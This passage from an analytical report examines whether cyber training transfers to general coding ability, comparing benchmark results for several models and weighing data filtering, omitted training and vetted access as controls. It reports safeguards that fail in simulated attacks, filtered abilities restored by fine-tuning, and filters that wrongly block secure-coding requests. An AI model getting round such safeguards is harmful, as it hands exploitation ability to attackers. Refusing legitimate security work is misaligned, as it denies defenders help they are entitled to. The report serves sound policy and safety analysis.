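| None | 5.3% | 5.7% | 12.5% | 10 |
| 4,000 general terminal recordings | 21.7% | 14.6% | 27.5% | 22 |
| 3,000 security recordings | 31.1% | 19.8% | 31.3% | 25 |
| 4,000 security recordings | 35.8% | 23.6% | 28.8% | 23 |

The paper's abstract reports that Qwen3-32B improved to 35.8% on LiveCVEBench and that the gains generalised to Terminal-Bench, where it reached 31.3%. These best scores come from two different models. The model that reached 35.8% on LiveCVEBench had more security training than the other and solved two fewer Terminal-Bench tasks.

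Training on 4,000 security recordings appears to add about 16 points on Terminal-Bench compared with the untrained model. But the model trained on security recordings scored only 1.25 points higher than one given the same amount of general terminal training (28.75 versus 27.5), a difference of one task. If the 80 tasks are independent trials, the standard error of that difference is about 7 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −13 to 15. Detecting even a true difference of three points would take about 1,800 tasks, without counting chance variation between training runs.

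The terminal training may have helped more than the security training on tasks outside security. The model trained on 4,000 security recordings gained 13 Terminal-Bench tasks, four in the benchmark's security category and nine outside it. The terminal-trained model gained 12, so it gained more outside security if no more than two of those were security tasks. Luo and colleagues say that their data "substantially outperforms" the terminal data on every benchmark, which is true of the two patching benchmarks but not of Terminal-Bench.

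The security training set was also more varied. It averaged about four recordings per task, while the terminal recordings came from only 400 tasks, with about ten recordings for each. This variety might have given the security data an advantage unrelated to security.

Most of the improvement probably came from imitating a capable agent. Before training, Qwen3-32B took about 16 steps per attempt and submitted fixes without checking them. The trained models averaged about 58 steps and tested their work. General terminal training alone produced 16.4 of the 30.5 points that the model could gain on LiveCVEBench, so more than half of the improvement in security patching required no security tasks.

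Training on ordinary software engineering tasks is an even more demanding comparison for vulnerability training. *daVinci-Env* (2026) reports that after such training, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gained more than 29 points on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and improved on all three mathematics tests. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed at 83.57. If a future study finds that vulnerability training improves coding and mathematics but not factual knowledge, the result will match what ordinary coding practice produces.

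### Forgetting

Training on a narrow subject can also make a model worse at other tasks, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, or just forgetting. This happens because a model's abilities all depend on the same weights. Training on security text changes those weights to improve the model's predictions of security text, even if the changes make it worse at arithmetic or French.

The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing general data into the narrow training. If *r* is the general share of the mixture, training reduces this quantity:

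*(1 − r) × error on security data + r × error on general data*

When *r* is zero, a change that slightly improves security counts as progress even if it ruins arithmetic. With enough general data in the mixture, the damage to arithmetic outweighs the security gain, so the change no longer counts as progress. However, this leaves less of the budget for security.

Another remedy is to merge the specialised model with the original by blending their weights. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) tested this on German-language medical models. In all eight combinations of model family and size, the merged model matched or beat the original's average score on general tests.

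Early security models show some forgetting. Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B and Trend Micro's Primus, both from 2025, continued the pretraining of Llama 3.1 8B models on security text. *RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026) reports new tests of both, alongside a model of the same name that starts from Qwen3-8B-Base. Two later projects, Alibaba's XekRung (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026, *XekRung Technical Report*) and MiST (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, 2026), also specialised Qwen3 models and tested them more widely. The table gives average scores for each model and the one it was compared with.

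| Model | Compared with | Security tests | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 75.4 → 76.9 | 61.2 → 60.2 |
| Primus-Base | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 68.5 → 71.7 | 68.2 → 64.8 |
| Primus-Merged | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 68.5 → 71.2 | 68.2 → 66.7 |
| RedSage, after pretraining only | Qwen3-8B-Base | 80.8 → 84.6 | 70.9 → 69.2 |
| XekRung 8B | Qwen3-8B | 72.0 → 81.0 | 73.3 → 72.5 |
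| MiST 8B | Qwen3-8B | 48.6 → 61.7 | 82.5 → 85.8 |
| MiST 32B | Qwen3-32B | 54.6 → 63.2 | 89.1 → 90.7 |

The groups used different tests, so only the change within a row means much. The general averages cover knowledge, reading, common sense, mathematics and following instructions, but none includes a coding test. This is a serious gap in the evidence on whether cyber training improves other abilities.

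Foundation-Sec-8B lost only 0.9 points on average, but its MMLU score fell from 66.3 to 63.6. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error of that difference is about 0.6 points, and the drop is very unlikely to be noise in the test. Primus-Base lost 3.4 points on general tests and Primus-Merged lost 1.5, though their security gains were nearly the same. This is consistent with merging reducing the loss, although the two versions may differ in other ways.

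RedSage's general average fell by 1.6 points even with replay of general educational web pages at a 30% ratio. Most of the loss was in common-sense and science questions, while arithmetic held up. This stage comes closer than any other part of the study to isolating the effect of security data, and the decline was small.

The paper's abstract is much more optimistic, stating that the full training process can "help to improve general reasoning and instruction-following" and citing a gain of 5.05 points on general tests. That figure compares the finished RedSage with the instruction-tuned version of Foundation-Sec-8B, a different model built on Llama. RedSage's advantage over Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's own finished version of the same base model, is larger, at 8.4 points.

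Security data probably explains little of RedSage's 8.4-point lead over Qwen3-8B. After the pretraining stage, Suryanto and colleagues fine-tuned the model on security conversations together with general data covering summarising, planning, numerical work and scripting, then trained it on general preferences. They had no version fine-tuned on the general data alone. Qwen3-8B also scored only 56.7 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, which is 23 points below its own base model. That low score looks more like trouble with the test's format than a loss of common sense, and it accounts for 3.3 points of RedSage's lead.

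### Gains and losses inside an average

XekRung's general average hardly changed, which Zeng and colleagues describe as minimal degradation. Scores on the 35 individual tests moved more, with 16 rising and 19 falling. The average change was −0.8 points, but the typical change in either direction was 2.6 points. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 62.2 to 70.4. SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, fell from 69.6 to 56.0, and LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 44.2 to 32.2.

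XekRung's gains on MMLU-Pro and on the mathematics test MATH, where it rose 2.5 points, may not show that security training improves other abilities. About 30% of its reinforcement learning tasks were general reasoning tasks, and its fine-tuning examples also included general ones. Either set could have produced the gains without the security data. The losses are easier to attribute to specialisation, though a change in how the model phrases its answers could also lower its score on a reading test.

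The security results show that some cyber training transfers little, even to other security tests. XekRung was trained with reinforcement learning to classify the weakness behind a vulnerability, rate its severity and extract attack techniques from reports. Its security average rose by 9.0 points, of which 5.3 came from the three tests of those skills and 2.2 from CTIBench-MCQ, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about threats. Scores on the remaining 11 security tests rose by an average of just 2.2 points.

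The CTIBench-MCQ result may also overstate the real progress. Zeng and colleagues measured Qwen3-8B at 37.6% on the test, but Ovadia and colleagues measured it at 58.2% and Suryanto and colleagues at 62.8%. Differences in prompting and how the tester reads the answers can apparently shift a score by 25 points.

MiST is the only model in the table whose general average rose. In the 8-billion-parameter version, almost all of the rise came from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where the score went from 77.1 to 89.8. MMLU rose by 1.5 points, instruction following fell by 1.5, and arithmetic barely changed. The larger MiST shows the same pattern. Ovadia and colleagues suspect that the general instruction data they included at every stage kept the scores up.

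In one experiment, the MiST researchers skipped the training on security text and gave Qwen3-8B-Base only the later fine-tuning. Its security average was 57.6, compared with 62.4 for the version that had both. They report only its security scores, but its ARC-Challenge score would show whether the science gain needed the security text or came from fine-tuning alone. The comparison with Qwen3-8B also includes the difference between Alibaba's post-training and the researchers' own, because the smaller MiST started from the base model rather than the finished one.

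### How far the results carry over to frontier models

The studies based on security text provide the least evidence about frontier training. Their tests mostly measure knowledge, such as which category a weakness belongs to, while the horizontal claim is about finding and fixing flaws in programs. MiST 8B gained 13.1 points on its security average, but when given a vulnerable function and its patched version, it still judged both correctly only 10% of the time, or 15% when prompted to reason first. Huang and colleagues found that even a high score in flaw detection may reflect surface patterns in the code rather than understanding.

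A frontier model's training data also already includes most of this material. RedSage's extra pretraining used 11.8 billion tokens, about 0.03% of the 36 trillion used to train Qwen3-8B-Base. Training a large model on more security text is unlikely to make it noticeably better at anything outside security.

The forgetting in these studies is probably worse than a frontier developer would see, because it occurs when a model finishes general training and then trains for a long period on one subject. A developer that adds vulnerability tasks to a broad mixture keeps training the model on everything else at the same time, which is equivalent to replay with a very high share of general data. GLM-5.3 is consistent with this: it improved on every benchmark for which Z.ai published both its score and its predecessor's. However, if security tasks are a small share of the mixture, any benefit from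 them would also be small and hard to separate from the effects of the other training data.

OpenAegis and the models in *CVE-Factory* are more relevant, because they learned from long attempts at realistic tasks. But they learned habits such as checking their work from another model, by imitating it. The strongest models already have those habits and have no stronger public model to copy, so they must learn mostly from their own successes and failures in reinforcement learning. An improvement from 10 Terminal-Bench tasks to 23 is therefore a poor guide to how training on the same security tasks would affect a frontier model. The tasks might teach it very little beyond security, or they might teach skills that only an already competent agent can learn, such as keeping several competing explanations in mind while searching a large codebase. Experiments on models that still submit untested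 fixes can't show which is true.

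## Whether cyber ability can be held back without weakening the rest

Most training studies add security data to a model's training and test whether its other abilities improve. A developer can also run the reverse test by leaving cyber tasks out. If cyber is a horizontal skill, the resulting model should be worse at something else than a model trained with those tasks, and the size of that difference is the transfer defined earlier.

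Leaving cyber tasks out of training may not keep a model from becoming good at hacking, because general progress can also improve cyber ability. A model trained without cyber tasks could code just as well and still learn to break into networks. In that case, cyber would be a poor candidate for a horizontal skill, and leaving it out would do little for safety.

### Anthropic's attempts

Anthropic tried to reduce cyber ability in Claude Opus 4.7 without reducing the model's other abilities. It released the model in April 2026, shortly after restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview. In the announcement, Anthropic says that during training "we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", but it doesn't explain the method. The news site The Decoder made a stronger claim, that Anthropic "deliberately throttles" the model's cyber capabilities.

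In the announcement, Anthropic reports no loss of coding ability and calls Opus 4.7 a notable improvement on Opus 4.6 in advanced software engineering, especially on the hardest tasks. The commentator thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, describes the new model's cyber ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6. A successful selective reduction would produce this combination of better coding and level cyber ability, but there is no published score for the same model trained without the reduction. Without it, coding might have improved even more, and cyber ability might still have stayed level.

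Anthropic "intentionally avoided" training its next two Opus models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 (July 2026), on cyber tasks, according to its *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. The table compares both with Mythos 5, a restricted model that is stronger at security. The coding scores in the last column are from the generally available Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with different safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.

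| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 / Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (coding) | 69.2% | 79.2% | 80% |
| DeepSWE (coding) | 59.0% | 68.8% | 69.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
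| CyScenarioBench: multistage attacks | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

In Anthropic's own OSS-Fuzz test, a model looks for unknown flaws in about 830 entry points to open-source software and tries to exploit them. In the Firefox test, the model starts from known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine.

The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is stronger evidence than Mythos Preview that general training improves cyber ability, because Anthropic says explicitly that it did not deliberately train either Opus model on cyber tasks. The odds of solving a DeepSWE task rose by a factor of 1.5, while the odds of producing a working Firefox exploit rose by a factor of 11. Like Mythos Preview, both models had probably still seen security material in their general training data. Even so, leaving out deliberate cyber training clearly didn't keep Opus 5 from becoming a capable attacker. In the UK AI Security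 Institute's tests, an early version completed the whole attack on The Last Ones, a simulated company network, in eight of ten attempts, and the institute judged it comparable to Mythos 5.

The UK institute had already drawn a similar conclusion from other models. The Decoder reports that after testing GPT-5.5, the institute described cyberattack capability as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. GPT-5.5 is weaker evidence of this than Opus 5, because OpenAI had by then begun training general models to find vulnerabilities.

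Omission held back exploitation, if anything. Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but produced far fewer working exploits. The OSS-Fuzz counts are small, with 4 complete exploits for Opus 5 and 13 for Mythos 5. A split at least that lopsided would happen about 5% of the time if each exploit had been equally likely to come from either model. The Firefox result is much harder to explain by chance.

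But the lack of cyber training may not explain the gap. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes it only partly to avoiding such training, and also suggests that some tasks need a bigger model. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, which fits the idea that it is smaller. Anthropic reportedly didn't train Mythos Preview on cyber tasks either, and if the same is true of Mythos 5, the lack of such training can't explain the gap at all. Sonnet 5, a cheaper Claude model that Anthropic says had no targeted cyber training, built no complete ExploitBench exploits. Three models without that training produced 0, 2 and 99 exploits on the same test, so general capability matters a great deal.

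Any gap soon closed. In September, Opus 5.5 matched or beat the newer Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation Anthropic reported in the Opus 5.5 *System Card* (2026). This would count against leaving cyber tasks out of training as a safety measure only if Anthropic had also left them out of Opus 5.5's training.

On coding, Opus 5 came within a point of Fable 5 on both tests in the table. On FrontierBench, a set of hard terminal tasks, it led by nearly ten points, 43.3% to 33.8%. These comparisons may overstate how well Opus 5 does against Fable 5, because Fable 5's safety filters send some requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's FrontierBench runs, that happened in 26% of Fable 5's attempts and 4% of Opus 5's. A comparison with Mythos 5 avoids some of this problem. On ProgramBench, where the model must rebuild a program from its compiled form and its documentation, Mythos 5 passed 84%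 of the hidden tests after one session and Opus 5 passed 83%. However, Opus 4.8 passed 80%, so that benchmark doesn't separate these models very well.

A model can therefore be among the best available at coding without deliberate cyber training. This rules out the strongest version of the horizontal claim, that a developer needs cyber tasks to build a top coding model. Cyber training could still help modestly, but Anthropic hasn't published a comparison of models trained with and without it on the same budget.

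### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is the most striking case of a model whose coding and cyber abilities seem to have diverged. The model page *GLM-5.3* lists K3's scores beside those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8. The last column is Sol's odds of success divided by K3's.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol's odds ÷ K3's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 85.0 | 88.8 | 1.05 |
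| DeepSWE | 67.5 | 58.0 | 72.7 | 1.3 |
| CyberGym | 80.0 | 78.1 | 83.6 | 1.3 |
| ExploitGym (two hours) | 36 of 869 | 80 of 869 | 216 of 869 | 7.7 |
| ExploitBench | 32.2 | 40.0 | 76.5 | – |

K3 has a large deficit only when it has to turn a flaw into a working exploit. Its deficit on CyberGym, where it has to trigger a known flaw, is about the same size as its deficit on DeepSWE. Opus 5 shows a milder version of this pattern when compared with Mythos 5. Models' ability to find and confirm flaws seems to keep up with their programming ability, but their ability to exploit flaws can fall well behind.

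The UK institute and CAISI tested K3 jointly in July. CAISI (2026) reports that K3 did not use any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws to run code of its choosing, while the most cyber-capable models did so with 20 on average. Bad luck can't explain that gap, since even a model with a 7% chance of success on each flaw would fail on all 41 only about one time in twenty. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5, though K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

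Z.ai's ExploitBench figure for K3 matches the governments' figure to the decimal, and Z.ai describes running that benchmark only on GLM-5.3, so the two figures are probably the same result published twice. The joint evaluation also included no coding tests, so the view that K3's abilities are uneven depends on combining the evaluation's results with scores from other sources.

### Why K3 is uneven

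The simplest explanation, and a plausible one, is that Moonshot gave K3 little practice at exploitation, though its public account of the training leaves unclear whether any of the model's specialist teachers covered security. The explanation also looks incomplete because Opus 4.8 did better than K3 on both exploitation benchmarks, even though Anthropic kept it off cyber tasks and it is weaker than K3 at programming by the DeepSWE score.

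Another explanation is that K3 was trained to imitate another model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot trained K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. The article itself infers that a model trained on Claude's answers would get many examples of programming but very few of exploitation, because Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive requests.

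Even if the allegation is true, some details don't fit the inference. Fable 5 came out in June, about five weeks before K3, which would have left Moonshot little time to collect its answers and train on them, though Moonshot could also have used answers from earlier Claude models. Fable's filters also blocked requests to find vulnerabilities in source code, so K3 should have been weak at CyberGym as well, unless it learned that skill from ordinary coding. Imitation also doesn't always produce a model that is poor at security. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) disputes a White House memorandum's claim that distilled models fall short of the originals, and gives the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.1 as a counterexample.

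It hardly matters for the horizontal claim which of these explanations is right, because under both, K3 saw few examples of exploitation and still became a very good programmer. The allegation is relevant to other questions, such as whether Moonshot broke Anthropic's terms.

Z.ai's time limits on ExploitGym explain part of the gap, because K3 writes only 40 tokens per second, against 115 for GLM-5.3. Writing without interruption, K3 would produce 288,000 tokens in two hours and 864,000 in six, slightly more than GLM-5.3 would produce in two. K3 solved 70 tasks in six hours, while GLM-5.3 solved 105 in two. With roughly equal amounts of text, GLM-5.3's lead therefore shrinks from about three to one to three to two. Sol's lead over K3 shrinks much less, since Sol solved 293 tasks in six hours. ExploitBench limits turns instead of time, so K3's speed can't explain its result there.

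CAISI and the UK institute turned off the American models' external safeguards. This didn't bias the comparison against K3, because K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the tasks. A more serious limitation is that the institutes could run only a selection of tests on K3 because of how it was hosted, and CAISI's overall estimate of its cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone.

The security company Irregular tested K3 on a wider range of tasks and found it less lopsided. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model did well on short, well-defined tasks, including some in browser exploitation and memory corruption, and was the first open-weight model to complete one of the company's multistage attack scenarios. It completed none of the open-ended research tasks on real targets. Irregular thinks the remaining gap has less to do with basic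 security knowledge than with staying coherent and recovering from setbacks over long operations. If so, K3's strong results on DeepSWE are odd, because those tasks are also long. Perhaps they aren't long enough to expose the problem, or perhaps the habits that keep a programming job on track don't fully carry over to an attack. In that case, habits learned from attacks might not fully carry over to programming either.

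### Filtering the training data

Leaving out practice tasks is a mild intervention, because the base model was already trained on a lot of text about security. A developer could go further and remove material on a dangerous subject from the pretraining data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues for starting this early because a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it.

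Filtering training data has worked in biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that it greatly reduced a language model's knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, to the level of guessing on some tests, with only minor effects on general ability. The effect is also fairly durable. *Shaping capabilities* cites an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues in which a filtered model with 6.9 billion parameters was ten times as robust to hostile fine-tuning as models protected by the best methods applied after training. The effect doesn't seem to fade with size either, at least among small models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford, who tested models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in the larger ones.

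No published study appears to have filtered security data in this way and then measured the model's coding ability. Filtering might well do more damage here than in biology, where the unwanted material is easier to separate. Evo 2, a model of DNA, could be trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, because those genomes form a recognisable category. Security knowledge, however, is scattered through ordinary software. The repair to the classroom program is one line that rejects any number above twelve, and working programs contain huge numbers of similar lines. Removing them all would leave the model with fewer examples of careful programming, and it might then write code with more vulnerabilities.

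Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents would help with some of this. *Shaping capabilities* notes that unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents throws away good data. A token filter could cut a paragraph about attacks from a programming manual and keep the rest. But it could do little about the line in the classroom program, which is both good coding practice and a security patch.

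Filtering a model's training data may also make it worse at recognising what it should refuse. *Shaping capabilities* mentions research in which reducing unwanted content in pretraining made it harder to get the model to refuse correctly on that subject. A developer might have to choose between limiting what a model learns about cyberattacks and having it reliably tell them from routine maintenance.

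Researchers could test the horizontal claim directly by removing security data from a model's training set, replacing it with an equal amount of ordinary code, and comparing coding scores. The results would be easiest to interpret if they removed text about attacks separately from security patches, because patches are also programming examples.

### Omission or controlled access

If cyber ability can be cleanly separated from a model's other abilities, a developer can leave out the cyber data and sell the model to anyone. If it can't, the developer has to control who uses the ability, through vetted access, monitoring and staged release. Opus 5 complicates the first option. Anthropic left out cyber tasks without visibly weakening the model's coding, but the model became so capable that the company still gave it safeguards much like those on Fable 5. One system monitors the model's internal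 activity during every conversation, and a second model reviews whatever that system flags. Customers can ask Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code, but they need special permission to have it write exploits or carry out penetration tests.

Leaving cyber ability out of a model also deprives defenders of it, whether or not the ability would have improved the model's other skills. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which argues for giving defenders better access to AI than attackers have, pairs each offensive capability with a defensive use of much the same skill. For example, it pairs writing malicious software with building and automating security tools.

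Vetted access avoids this loss. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access. Security teams can apply for the tier their work requires, and the generally available models block most cyber work. Anthropic can do this with a single underlying model by changing the safeguards around it, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI also uses access tiers, but trains separate versions that refuse less. Under either arrangement, the developer can train on whatever it likes and restrict how the model is used, without having to settle whether cyber training improves coding.

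These controls can also get in the way of ordinary customers. Anthropic acknowledges that its filters still produce false alarms on secure coding, though it expected the filters on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. The filters are imprecise because a request to trace how a typed number reaches the wrong part of memory looks much the same whether it comes from a programmer or an attacker. This overlap between ordinary programming and cyber work also makes it plausible that cyber training improves a model's other abilities.

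Developers who publish their models' weights can't rely on access controls for long. Axios reported that Z.ai delayed the public release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks and gave only selected security partners access until then. Z.ai then released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the standing registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their strongest cyber models. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. They report that critics consider such measures harder to enforce once others can download and alter the model. Fasano and colleagues report that GLM-5.3's safeguards failed between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated attacks by researchers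 at Anthropic, a competitor.

Staged release can still help if defenders use the time. Fasano and colleagues credit the restricted release of Mythos Preview with the discovery of more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. That head start lasted about five months. A two-week head start gives defenders much less time.

Whether cyber ability can be separated from the rest therefore matters much more to an open-weight developer, because after release the developer can withhold only abilities that are missing from the weights, and only until somebody trains them back in. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* measures how much computing it takes to restore a filtered ability by fine-tuning. Restoring cyber ability may take little computing. The CVE-Factory researchers needed only 4,000 recorded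 examples to make a model much better at security patching, though patching is very different from building exploits.
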